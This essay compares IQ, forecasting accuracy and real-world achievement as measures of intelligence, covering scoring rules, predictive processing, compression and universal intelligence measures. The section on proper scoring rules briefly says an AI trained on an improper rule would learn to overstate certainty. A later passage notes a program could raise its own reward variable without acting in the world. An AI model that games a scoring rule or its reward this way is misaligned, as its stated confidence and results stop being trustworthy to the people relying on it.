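# Is predictive accuracy the right measure of intelligence? Forecasting skill, IQ and real-world achievement compared

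## What is being compared: IQ, forecasting accuracy and achievement

For more than a century, psychologists have measured intelligence with batteries of short mental tests, which today usually produce an IQ score. A rival proposal is to judge a mind by how well it predicts events. Someone who puts a 75% chance on a government falling by June has made a forecast that anyone can check later, and a few hundred such forecasts make a track record. The best forecasters, the people with the highest IQs and those who build companies or make discoveries may be different people. The dispute is over which kind of evidence is more informative about intelligence.

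In 2025, Elon Musk said that "the ability to predict the future is the best measure of intelligence", as quoted in Axio, a philosophy blog. He was promoting the results of Grok 4, a language model from his company xAI, on FutureX, a forecasting benchmark for AI. Donald Trump had already posted a version in capital letters that April, calling prediction the best "definition" of intelligence. Gapingvoid's *How to Predict the Future* (2025) credits that version to Musk. Medial's *You can measure intelligence by its ability to predict the future* gives a longer Musk quotation without a date or a source. In it, he calls prediction "probably" the right metric and says that if somebody claims a person or an AI is very intelligent, the way to check is to look at how good their predictions are.

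### Definition and measure

A definition states what something is, while a measure is a way of finding out how much of it there is. Temperature, for example, has to do with the motion of particles, and the height of a mercury column is good evidence of it. People rarely confuse the definition with the measure for temperature, but they often do for intelligence. If Musk's line is a definition, poor forecasters are unintelligent by stipulation, and no study could show otherwise. If it is a claim about measurement, forecasting accuracy can be compared with IQ and other evidence, and may turn out to be a worse measure.

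Objections to Musk's claim often address it only as a definition of intelligence or only as a way to measure it. Axio imagines a weather oracle that forecasts perfectly and never acts, and compares the claim to calling eyesight the best measure of athletic ability. The oracle is a fair counterexample to the definition, at least for anyone who thinks intelligence includes choosing and acting. It is a much weaker objection to the measure, since resting heart rate is a useful sign of fitness even though a low pulse is not what anyone means by being fit. The eyesight comparison does concern measurement. Eyesight is a poor guide to athletic ability because many poor athletes see well, but the comparison assumes that many otherwise unimpressive people likewise forecast well, which would need to be tested.

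Another approach defines intelligence by what it does. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the case by analogy with engines. A rocket engine and an electric motor have little in common inside, but both turn some other form of energy into motion, so both are engines. By the same reasoning, anything that does the work of intelligence is an intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares divide that work into prediction and "steering", their word for bringing about chosen outcomes. They don't object to other people using the word "intelligence" differently. A definition of this kind is closer to a measure, since the natural way to find out how intelligent something is would be to see how much of this work it does.

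Psychology also defines intelligence more broadly than it tests it. Macmillan's *The Practice and Theory of Intelligence Testing*, a textbook chapter, quotes the psychologist Robert Sternberg's definition of intelligence as the mental activity needed to adapt to, shape and select an environment. In the tests the chapter describes, people repeat strings of digits and copy patterns with blocks. These tasks are not what Sternberg defined, so the case for the tests has to be that people who do well on them are also good at adapting to, shaping and selecting their environments.

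### How an IQ score is built

Most IQ tests that psychologists give in person descend from one David Wechsler developed in the 1930s. The fourth edition of the adult version, since replaced by a fifth, has ten core subtests. Three are verbal (vocabulary, general knowledge and explaining how two things are alike), and three use visual puzzles, including matrices, where the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. Two test working memory, and two test speed at simple symbol tasks.

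The raw total means little by itself, so the test's publishers convert it into a position relative to a large sample of people who took the test earlier, with the average set at 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About 68% of people therefore score between 85 and 115, and about 95% between 70 and 130. A person at 140 ranks much higher than a person at 70, but the scale gives no basis for calling them twice as intelligent, because an IQ is a rank rather than an amount of intelligence.

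Why add up such different tasks at all? In the early twentieth century the British psychologist Charles Spearman gave people dozens of mental tests and found that the scores always correlated positively, provided the sample was large enough. People who do well at vocabulary tend to do well at memory span and at visual patterns too. Most of these correlations lie between 0.3 and 0.6, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one. Spearman proposed that every test draws partly on one common factor, *g*, and partly on something specific to that test. In the simplest form of the model,

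score on test i = (loading of test i × g) + specific part,

and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A test with a loading of 0.7 and another with 0.6 should correlate at 0.42. Averaging many varied tests lets the specific parts roughly cancel and leaves mostly g, which is why a full battery is a better measure of g than any single puzzle.

The positive correlations are among the most solid findings in psychology. Their cause is less clear, since a statistical factor could reflect one underlying capacity or several that tend to go together. Raymond Cattell, Spearman's student, split g into fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, which comes from what a person has learned. An analogy that requires knowing the word "regatta" tests crystallized intelligence. Fluid ability peaks at around 20 to 25, while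 crystallized ability typically grows until about 50 or later. A forecaster judging whether a leader will survive the year presumably needs both, so a matrix test alone would be an incomplete stand-in for IQ in any comparison with forecasting.

### How forecasts are scored

Let p be the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a single yes-or-no question,

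Brier score = (p − o)²

and the score for a track record is the mean over all its questions. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score is

log score = ln(probability given to what actually happened),

where 0 is perfect and everything else is negative. A 75% forecast that comes true gets a Brier score of (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 and a log score of ln 0.75, or about −0.29.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
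|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

Published Brier scores for the same yes-or-no forecast can differ by a factor of two, because some count the squared error for one answer and others add the squared errors for both. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011, added both. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) explains that on the project's scale, which runs from 0 to 2, a 75% forecast of an event that happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Halving the project's figures for yes-or-no questions puts them on the 0 to 1 scale.

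Both rules are "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. *If Anyone Builds It* gives an example of an obvious rule that lacks this property, a reward equal to the probability the forecaster put on the right answer. Suppose the forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely. Saying 80% scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average (the site gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term), while saying 100% scores 0.8. The rule rewards exaggeration, so an AI trained on it would learn to claim certainty every time.

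The Brier score removes the temptation. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster can't change it. The first term is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q in either direction. In the 80% case, an honest forecast has an average penalty of 0.16, while a forecast of 100% has an average penalty of 0.20. Under the log score, the honest forecast has an expected score of about −0.50, while the forecast of 100% has an expected score of minus infinity, because a single miss scores minus infinity.

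The log score also stays the same however a question is divided, a property that If Anyone Builds It emphasizes. Someone who gives 80% to a blue sky and, if the sky is blue, 75% to dry ground has given 60% to "blue and dry". Since ln 0.8 + ln 0.75 = ln 0.6, scoring the two parts separately gives the same total as scoring the whole. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that there is, roughly speaking, only one really good way to evaluate predictions, but in practice the choice of rule still matters.

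Two hypothetical forecasters predict the same ten events, nine of which happen. One gives every event an 80% chance, and the other gives every event 99%. The bolder forecaster does slightly better on the Brier score (0.098 against 0.100, where lower is better), but the cautious one does clearly better on the log score (−0.36 against −0.47, where higher is better). Accuracy is objective in that it depends on what actually happens, but two reasonable scoring rules can rank the same people differently because they differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes.

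Calibration is a separate matter. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, those given 90% about 90% of the time, and so on. Calibration is useful to know because a reader can correct for consistent overconfidence by lowering the stated confidence. But it is easy to be well calibrated without knowing anything. Greenberg and M.'s *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?* gives the example of someone who is perfectly calibrated because they answer every yes-or-no question by flipping a coin and claim 50% confidence.

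Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, one forecaster says 30% every morning. Another can tell which half of the days have a 10% chance of rain and which half have a 50% chance, and forecasts those numbers. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first averages a Brier score of 0.21 and the second a better 0.17. The 0.04 difference comes from telling the days apart, which statisticians call resolution. The Brier score measures both calibration and resolution, which is the main reason to prefer it to a calibration chart as a measure of skill.

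A raw hit rate, the share of predictions that came true, doesn't account for how hard the predictions were. Greenberg and M., who found that about 16% of Musk's own dated predictions came true on time, compare it to archery: hitting 16% of shots is terrible at a large target ten feet away but might be superb at distant drones from the back of a galloping horse. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, where lower is better, have the same problem. Nobody can expect to beat 0.25 on fair coin tosses, while a mediocre forecaster can do far better than that on questions with obvious answers. Scores are comparable when people answer the same questions or when the scores are adjusted for difficulty. IQ testers solve the same problem by giving everyone a standard test and comparing them with a reference sample.

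The choice of questions can also make forecasters look better than they are. Gapingvoid describes how professional seers make a hundred predictions and advertise the five that come true, or make predictions so vague that some later event will fit. Forecasters can also help cause the event they predict. When the investor Bill Ackman called Herbalife a pyramid scheme in 2012, with a billion dollars bet against it, the accusation itself helped lower the share price. Greenberg and M. required a deadline, since a prediction without one can never turn out false, and left out predictions that Musk could easily make come true. That exclusion is right for a test of foresight, but someone who thinks intelligence is mostly about making things happen might say it removed the interesting cases.

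### What counts as achievement

Achievement means success outside tests, such as doing a job well, earning money, making a discovery or building a company. Researchers can measure some of these fairly directly, for instance through supervisors' ratings of job performance, but none of them reflects ability alone.

Opportunity is the most obvious confounder. People with higher IQs are much more likely to become doctors, lawyers and scientists, but Macmillan points out that these professions require long education, so a higher IQ might in theory lead to them through success at school. In that case, a high IQ may help people enter a profession without making them better at the work. Money also creates opportunity. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of Warren Buffett, who put money into a struggling Bank of America and was $12 billion richer six years later. An equally confident and correct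 investor with a thousandth of the capital would have made, at best, about a thousandth as much.

Luck also affects achievement. If a thousand people each call ten coin tosses, the chances are better than even that at least one gets all ten right, and that person will look like a genius to anyone who did not see the other 999. Many famous fortunes rest on a few large decisions, a much smaller sample than a tournament forecaster's record. Effort affects both achievement and forecasting accuracy. Mellers and colleagues found that training, time spent deliberating and frequent updating were all associated with better accuracy, so a forecasting track record is partly an achievement itself. That may be a strength if intelligence is something people show over months of work, or a weakness if the aim is to separate ability from diligence.

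### What a good measure needs

A measure has to be reliable, meaning that it ranks people in much the same order when repeated. Mellers and colleagues found surprisingly consistent individual differences in a forecasting tournament, using more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years. This goes against the sceptical position, which they describe as the view that politics is so unpredictable that an accurate forecaster is just someone whose preconceptions happened to match events. If that were true, this year's best forecasters would be average next year.

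Unreliability also hides real relationships. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second).

Suppose the true correlation between IQ and forecasting skill is 0.6, the IQ test has a reliability of 0.9, and a short forecasting record has a reliability of only 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.40. A researcher who didn't correct for measurement error would conclude that the two abilities are more distinct than they are. Much of the argument over whether forecasting is "more than IQ" depends on making this correction properly.

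A measure needs to be valid as well as reliable, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. Adult height can be measured extremely reliably, but it would be a poor test of intelligence. Validity is hard to establish when people disagree about what a test should measure. Alfred Binet, who devised the ancestor of modern IQ tests with Théophile Simon in France in 1905, kept a question only if more of the children whom teachers rated highly got it right than of those whom teachers rated poorly. Binet knew that this was circular, since the test was supposed to improve on teachers' judgment. Later psychologists have mostly checked IQ against success in school and work. Macmillan puts the correlation between IQ and school grades at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the study.

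A Brier score is a valid measure of forecasting accuracy because events, rather than a teacher or examiner, decide the right answer. Using it to measure intelligence requires the same kind of support that IQ needs, namely evidence that people who forecast well also do well at other things that call for intelligence. Ideally, it would also have incremental validity, which means that people's forecasting records improve predictions of how well they do at those things even when their IQ is already known.

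There are three main views. The first is that intelligence is accurate prediction, or at least shows most clearly in it. Musk's line is one example. Another is Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark that the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* presents as a way to evaluate the intelligence of language models. The second view is that intelligence is success in acting on the world, and prediction is only part of it. The third is that mental tests already measure intelligence well, and that good forecasting is largely the result of applying high general ability to the news.

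## The view that intelligence is accurate prediction

Musk states this view in a single sentence. Trond Tjøstheim and Andreas Stephens, who study cognition at Lund University in Sweden, develop it much more fully in *Intelligence as Accurate Prediction* (2022). They argue that the ability to produce accurate predictions approximates intelligence. Their claim allows for parts of intelligence that prediction doesn't cover, and critics have named several.

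*Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) defines accuracy as trueness and precision together, a distinction that engineers apply to measuring instruments. The paper illustrates it with shots at a target, which have trueness if they centre on the bullseye, however scattered they are, and precision if they land close together, even if they miss the bullseye. A prediction has trueness if the middle of its range matches the real value, and precision if the range is narrow. If the temperature at noon turns out to be 12°C, "somewhere from 0 to 24" was true but imprecise, and "between 17 and 18" was precise but not true. The logarithmic score rewards both, because a narrow forecast gains when it is right and loses heavily when it is wrong.

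This kind of accuracy can be very narrow. A tick waits on a plant until it detects butyric acid, which mammals give off, and then lets go. In effect it predicts that there is blood below, and it is right often enough to survive. Tjøstheim and Stephens hold that general intelligence also takes working memory and selective attention, which let an animal strip away the details of one situation, keep the pattern and use it to predict events in another. New Caledonian crows fish food out of crevices with tools, and Poth and colleagues report that the birds could bend a wire into a hook when no ready-made tool was available. An animal whose predictions carry over to more places depends less on one niche.

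This idea of transfer partly answers the most common objection. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that weather and earthquake forecasting systems would count as intelligent if intelligence were only prediction. But a weather model can't predict whether a colleague will resign, so it has accuracy without generality. This reply still implies that the model has a little intelligence. Many people already say the same of chess programs, but those who find the idea absurd won't be persuaded.

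Transfer also affects how to judge a person's forecasting record. An excellent score on elections alone would be weaker evidence of general intelligence than a slightly worse score across elections, epidemics and commodity prices. Accuracy on a single set of material may even depend on an accidental feature of that set. Poth and colleagues retell a case from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in which an image classifier seemed to separate photographs with animals from those without. Tests showed that it was detecting blurred backgrounds, which photographers tend to produce when they focus on an animal.

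### Prediction in the brain

Most people who hold this view single out prediction, rather than memory or reasoning, because of a theory of what brains do. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and then turned to neuroscience, popularized one such theory in the 2004 book *On Intelligence*. In Hawkins's memory-prediction account, the neocortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) stores sequences of patterns. Its lower regions handle fast-changing details, such as single notes, and its higher regions handle slower, more stable ones, such as the song. When a familiar sequence begins, the higher regions retrieve what came next and send it down as an expectation. If the input doesn't match, the mismatch travels upward and the person notices.

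Hawkins holds that to understand something is to be able to predict it. He gives the example of someone who comes home to find the knob on the front door moved by an inch, or the door slightly heavier, and notices within seconds despite never having thought about the knob's position. Behaviour, on his account, is only a sign of intelligence, and a person lying still in the dark and thinking is exercising intelligence too. He would therefore readily call Axio's weather oracle, which forecasts perfectly and never acts, intelligent.

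Predictive processing is a broader family of theories, which the philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark have done much to develop. Each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below it, and the lower level sends back only the difference between the prediction and what arrived. This saves traffic, since expected input needs no report. The brain then corrects its estimate, and the size of the correction depends on how reliable it takes the new signal to be. Suppose it expects a cup 10 centimetres away and the eyes report 14. If it treats the expectation and the report as equally reliable, the new estimate is 12. If it treats the report as three times as reliable, as it might in good light, the estimate is

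10 + ¾ × (14 − 10) = 13.

A person can eliminate a prediction error by revising the prediction or by changing the world to fit it. Chen gives the example of a student who allows 30 minutes to walk to school and is only halfway there after 20. The student can either expect class to start without them or run. *Predictive processing* theorists extend the second option to every bodily movement. *A Theory of Predictive Dissonance* describes predictions of movement as self-fulfilling: the brain predicts the sensations of typing, for example, and the fingers move because any other position would produce an error.

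Predictive theories of the brain give the claim about intelligence limited support, because the evidence for them is thinner than their popularity suggests. David Gamez, a computer scientist at Middlesex University, holds that prediction is the most important component of intelligence. Yet he writes in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* that there is little evidence for these theories, though they fit well with what scientists know about the brain.

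Even strong evidence for predictive processing wouldn't show that differences in intelligence between people are differences in predictive accuracy. If the theory is right, everyone's brain constantly predicts sensations, including the brains of people who are bad at forecasting elections. A theory of what all brains have in common doesn't explain how people differ in intelligence, just as the fact that all hearts pump blood doesn't show that the fastest runner has the strongest heart. Predicting how a doorknob will feel is also a very different task from estimating the probability of a coup. The theories make it plausible that prediction is fundamental to thought, but they can't establish that a Brier score is a good test of how well someone thinks.

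### The dark room

If brains exist to minimise prediction error, an obvious strategy for an animal is to find a dark, silent room and stay there. Its predictions would all come true because nothing would happen, but it would starve. Animals don't do this, and one that did would seem unintelligent, however accurate its predictions.

Defenders reply that the theory concerns prediction error over the long run, including errors about signals from inside the body. A starving animal in a dark room receives more and more signals that a living member of its species should not expect. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* discusses the example of low blood sugar. The body can release stored glucose by reflex, or the brain can temporarily give those low-level signals less weight and fulfil a longer-range prediction by preparing and eating a meal. Both responses reduce the error,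 but only the second requires leaving the room. The same article acknowledges that direct evidence for such bodily predictions was still lacking.

This reply probably rescues the theory of the brain, but it makes the theory less useful to anyone who wants to measure intelligence by accuracy. Poth and colleagues suggest that the temperature set on a thermostat can be interpreted as a prediction. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 16, that prediction is four degrees off as a forecast of the room's present temperature. Yet the thermostat works because it keeps the setting at 20 until the heating warms the room to match. The same is true of a hungry animal that "predicts" a full stomach. "Prediction" here covers both beliefs about what will happen and something very close to wants, and only the beliefs can earn a good Brier score. When Greenberg and M. excluded the predictions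 that Musk could easily make come true, they removed the kind that predictive processing uses to explain action.

The dark room problem is a weaker objection to the claim that accuracy measures intelligence, provided that someone else chooses the questions. Contestants in a forecasting tournament all face the same list, so they can't seek out easy things to predict, as an agent left to itself can.

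### Prediction as compression

Computer scientists have reached the same view through an argument that starts from codes and doesn't depend on the brain. The best possible code uses −log₂ p bits (0s or 1s) for an event to which the sender gave probability p, so more likely events get shorter codes.

Suppose someone wants to send a record of eight days' weather. One forecaster knows nothing and gives each of four kinds of weather a 25% chance, while another knows the local climate.

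| Weather | Days | Uninformed forecast | Code | Informed forecast | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 4 | 25% | 00 | 50% | 0 |
| Cloud | 2 | 25% | 01 | 25% | 10 |
| Rain | 1 | 25% | 10 | 12.5% | 110 |
| Snow | 1 | 25% | 11 | 12.5% | 111 |
| Whole record | 8 | | 16 bits | | 14 bits |

The total log scores for the eight days are −11.09 for the uninformed forecaster and −9.70 for the informed one. Dividing each by −ln 2 (about −0.69) gives 16 and 14, the lengths of the two messages. This holds for any forecasts, because

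message length in bits = −(total log score) / ln 2,

apart from a little rounding when the probabilities aren't neat powers of a half. Whoever has the better log score can always write the shorter message. A forecaster good enough to put 90% each day on the weather that actually came would need only about 1.2 bits for the eight days, or two or three in practice.

A fair count adds the length of the forecasting program to the length of the message, because the receiver needs the program to decode the message. Otherwise, a program that simply contained the record would need no message at all. The smallest possible total is essentially the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating ones and zeros have very low complexity, since a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses, which nobody can predict, almost certainly have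 no description much shorter than the list itself.

In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this into a general method of prediction. It starts with every program that could run on a universal computer, one able to imitate any other. Each program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The method discards programs whose output contradicts the data so far. The probability it gives each possible next symbol is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs predicting that symbol.

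Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, shows what the weights are for. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula

2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. The data can't decide between them. If the program for "double k" took 20 bits and the program for the polynomial took 50, Solomonoff's method would favour 10 over 58 by 2³⁰, or roughly a billion to one. The preference for simple explanations, which intelligence tests take for granted when they mark 58 wrong, follows from the arithmetic.

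In theory, the method very quickly learns to predict any sequence that follows a computable pattern, including patterns with an element of chance. This is a very strong case for regarding prediction as one general skill. But no machine can carry out the method, because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever produce an answer. There is also no compact substitute that works on everything. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that the simplest predictor able to handle all sequences up to a given complexity is about that complex itself. A real mind that predicts many kinds of things well must therefore contain a great deal of information, whether inherited or learned.

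Halmes also describes a test that José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado made from such sequences. They based the difficulty of each item on its complexity rather than on a psychologist's judgment, and people's scores were closely related to their IQs. This gives some support to the idea that IQ tests already measure a kind of prediction, but it is little evidence about forecasting world events. A number sequence contains everything needed to continue it, while knowing how central banks behave helps someone forecast next year's inflation.

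Language models have made the idea that prediction is equivalent to compression less abstract, because developers first train them to predict the next piece of text under what amounts to the log score. *Kolmogorov Theory · Primer*, a researcher's introduction to the idea, equates understanding data with finding a short program for it, and puts the best language models close to the theoretical limit on ordinary text. Nobody can check how close, because the limit isn't computable. The primer also holds that a mind does more than compress. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) accepts that smarter people tend to predict better, but questions whether the link found in humans and animals extends to every possible intelligence, as the mathematical theories assume.

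### Gamez's measure P

*P* (Gamez, 2025) presents a universal measure of intelligence, also called P, that anyone could work out for a person, a dog or a robot. The measure is meant to have a ratio scale, so that, unlike with IQ, it would make sense to call one agent twice as intelligent as another. Gamez's earlier paper, *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, sets out how such a measure could work.

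The calculation begins with an agent's predictions about its own future inputs, not about the world as an outsider sees it. If a robot with distance sensors, a dog and a human share a room, it would be unfair to mark the human down for failing to predict smells or the dog for failing to predict colours. For each prediction, Gamez compares the predicted probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on with the actual ones q₁, q₂ and so on, using a standard formula called the Hellinger distance:

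H = (1/√2) × √[(√p₁ − √q₁)² + (√p₂ − √q₂)² + …]

H is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch, so 1 − H measures success. If there is certainly a wall ahead, an agent that gives the wall 50% scores 0.46, one that gives it 90% scores 0.77, and one that is sure of it scores 1. Adding up these values over every input, every time step and every state of the environment that the agent can tell apart gives the total prediction match, PM. Then

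predictive intelligence in one environment = (K / L) × PM,

where L is the length of a record of the agent's predictions and K is the length of that record after compression. The ratio stands in for Kolmogorov complexity and works rather like the degree of difficulty in diving. An agent that says "50-50" forever about a fair coin matches the true probabilities perfectly, but its record compresses to almost nothing, so it earns almost no credit.

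A further correction deals with breadth. Without it, an agent could double its score by mastering two nearly identical mazes. Gamez therefore multiplies the sum over environments by

(complexity of all the environments described together) / (sum of their separate complexities).

Suppose an agent scores 100 in each of two environments. If the environments are almost the same, describing both takes little more than describing one, so the factor is about ½ and the total is about 100. If they have nothing in common, the factor is close to 1 and the total is close to 200. The formula therefore incorporates the transfer that Tjøstheim and Stephens require for general intelligence, and a weather model scores high on weather and low on anything else.

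Gamez tested the earlier version on a simulated agent in mazes. The agent has sensors for the squares in front, to the left and to the right, each of which can be empty, a wall or a reward, and another for the square it is on. It can turn or jump forward, and it predicts what its sensors will read after each move. Where it has no experience, it gives every possible reading the same probability. To find the true probabilities, Gamez switched off the agent's learning and had it try every move from every position. With learning back on, the program could track the agent's score as it explored. The 2025 work reports experiments with an agent in a virtual maze and an agent that predicts time-series data (measurements taken over time), and concludes that the measure is practical for both.

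An evaluator can find the true probabilities in a maze by replaying it from every position, but can't do this for an event such as an election, which happens only once. If the evaluator applied Gamez's match score to single outcomes, it would reward exaggeration. An agent that believed an event was 80% likely would average 0.59 by saying so and 0.80 by claiming certainty. The formula works in a laboratory that can sample the same situation many times, but comparing human forecasters would require a different scoring rule.

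Gamez discusses several other difficulties. An agent could fill its memory with counters that rise by one at every step and predict them all perfectly, so Gamez suggests giving less weight to internal states with little connection to the environment. Someone also has to decide which of a brain's or computer's many physical states count as its predictions, and different choices could give different scores. Because the total score grows with the size of the environment, Gamez considers taking its logarithm, but this would change the ratios between scores. In base 10, scores of 100 and 10,000 would become 2 and 4, so the second agent would count as twice as intelligent as the first instead of a hundred times.

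### Predictions or rewards

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the main rival universal measure, which adds up the rewards an agent can obtain across many environments. Gamez objects that rewards are only weakly connected to intelligence, even in people. Drinking beer and watching Netflix are very rewarding but take little thought, and clever people often set themselves goals they will probably never reach, such as a breakthrough in AI.

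The more convincing argument is that reward-based measures confuse strength with intelligence. Two agents work out the same good plan for moving a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to carry it out. A reward-based measure gives that agent a higher score, although the two are equally intelligent. Money can also help an agent carry out a plan, as it did for Warren Buffett. Gamez excludes both strength and money by scoring what agents expect rather than what they obtain.

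Machines raise further problems. Labelling a variable "reward" rather than "punishment" makes no difference to how a computer treats it, and a program might raise its own reward variable without doing anything in the world. An agent that can choose its goals might choose worthless ones. In an environment that flips at random between 0 and 1, it could adopt every possible pattern as a goal and succeed by doing nothing.

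That last argument is weaker than it seems. An agent can succeed by adopting every goal, much as it can score well by predicting its own counters, so both measures need a rule about what is worth achieving or predicting. The rock example is harder to answer, but there the difference between the agents is obviously physical. Many failures to turn a good prediction into a good result come from bad planning, impatience or poor judgment of other people, and it is much less clear that a measure of intelligence should ignore those.

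### Creativity and speed

Chen, citing Tjøstheim and Stephens, lists creativity, learning and speed of thought among the things that a prediction-based definition struggles to explain.

The view can account for learning. Gamez calls an agent's accumulated score its crystallized intelligence and defines fluid intelligence as the rate at which that score is rising. Psychologists use the term differently, and his definition strangely implies that an agent with nothing left to learn about its surroundings has no fluid intelligence. A simpler approach is to keep score from the beginning. For example, two forecasters might face 100 questions of a new type, each losing 1 bit per question until they see the pattern and 0.1 bits afterwards. If one sees it after 5 questions and the other after 50, they end up equally accurate, but the fast learner loses 14.5 bits in total and the slow one 55. A cumulative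 log score therefore measures learning speed, as long as the questions start before anyone has learned the pattern.

Speed of thought matters only when there is a deadline, because a prediction that comes too late doesn't count. Poth and colleagues mention a foraging animal that must judge where the food is before a competitor gets there. A tournament that allows several weeks per question would miss this ability almost entirely, while IQ tests measure at least some of it with timed tasks.

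Creativity is harder to explain as prediction, because prediction helps people judge ideas but they still have to come up with them. A rat that knows a maze will pause at a fork, and recordings from its hippocampus suggest that it runs through each path before choosing one. Poth and colleagues regard such mental rehearsal as the source of flexible thought, since it deals with what could happen as well as what is happening. But the rat already has two options in front of it, whereas an inventor has to think of a proposal before predicting its consequences. One could search through every possibility and predict the result of each, but most interesting problems have far too many.

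### The 2025 revision

In Chen's clearest counterexample, two people foresee rain with equal confidence, but only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence is accurate prediction, they are equally intelligent, whatever the second person's reasons for not taking one. Chen therefore adds the ability to benefit from predictions to the definition.

In a different revision of the account, Poth and colleagues describe intelligent behaviour in living things as adaptive control, meaning that an organism keeps itself going in a changing environment by making accurate predictions. A prediction has to be true enough, precise enough and early enough for the action that depends on it, and a wrong or late one wastes energy. They call the crucial step "re-concretisation", turning an abstract lesson back into something that works here and now. Northwestern crows, for example, hide food from other crows behind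 rocks, under clumps of grass or in river banks. *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025), a shorter conference paper on the same account, adds that the goal itself may need rethinking, since theft is less of a worry in summer, when food is plentiful.

Poth and colleagues use the idea to separate animals from AI. They argue that a trained ballet dancer can pick up salsa quickly from a feel for balance and momentum, whereas a language model trained on everything written about dance can only describe it. They also say that AI systems produce an output for a given input and then do nothing. This describes a chatbot answering a single question much better than it describes AI agents that act, check the results and try again for hours. We don't yet know whether such experience gives a machine what the dancer has, but a lack of feedback no longer separates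 AI from animals as clearly as their argument requires.

The revision also gives up an attractive feature of the original idea, a single scale on which to put a crow, a language model and a person. Poth and colleagues treat intelligence as relative to an organism's environment and needs, and they fault Gamez's measure for ignoring the different demands that animals and machines face. If they are right, even among people, a forecaster's accuracy would count towards intelligence only so far as it helped that forecaster to live and act. Someone who predicts foreign elections superbly as a hobby, and never uses the predictions, would have an excellent Brier score but, on this account, little adaptive control.

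## The view that intelligence is success in acting on the world

Many definitions of intelligence emphasize successful action, so they poorly fit a forecaster who never uses the forecasts. Wechsler, for instance, included the ability to act purposefully and deal effectively with one's surroundings. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter collected such definitions and looked for common features. Most describe someone who interacts with an environment, tries to succeed at something in it, and meets situations that nobody could fully prepare for. Legg and Hutter summarized these features as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

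In their version of the view, only results count. Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into two parts, predicting accurately and using those predictions. Chen does too, but in a different way.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter describe an agent that repeatedly chooses an action, after which its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing two is better, and an intelligent player will notice this and switch.

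The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(agent) = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V.

V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so none can dominate the sum through larger rewards. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, including those with an element of chance. Because there are infinitely many environments in the sum, they can't all have the same weight. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, here the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight, as in Solomonoff's method.

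Suppose only two environments existed. One is a game of finding which button gives a reward, with a 5-bit program, and the other is chess, with a 15-bit program. Real chess would need a much longer program.

| Agent | Reward in button game | Reward in chess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 × 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.028 |
| Chess computer | 0 | 1 | 1 × 2⁻¹⁵ ≈ 0.00003 |

The learner scores about 920 times as high as the chess computer, although it can't play chess at all. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a very basic program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened.

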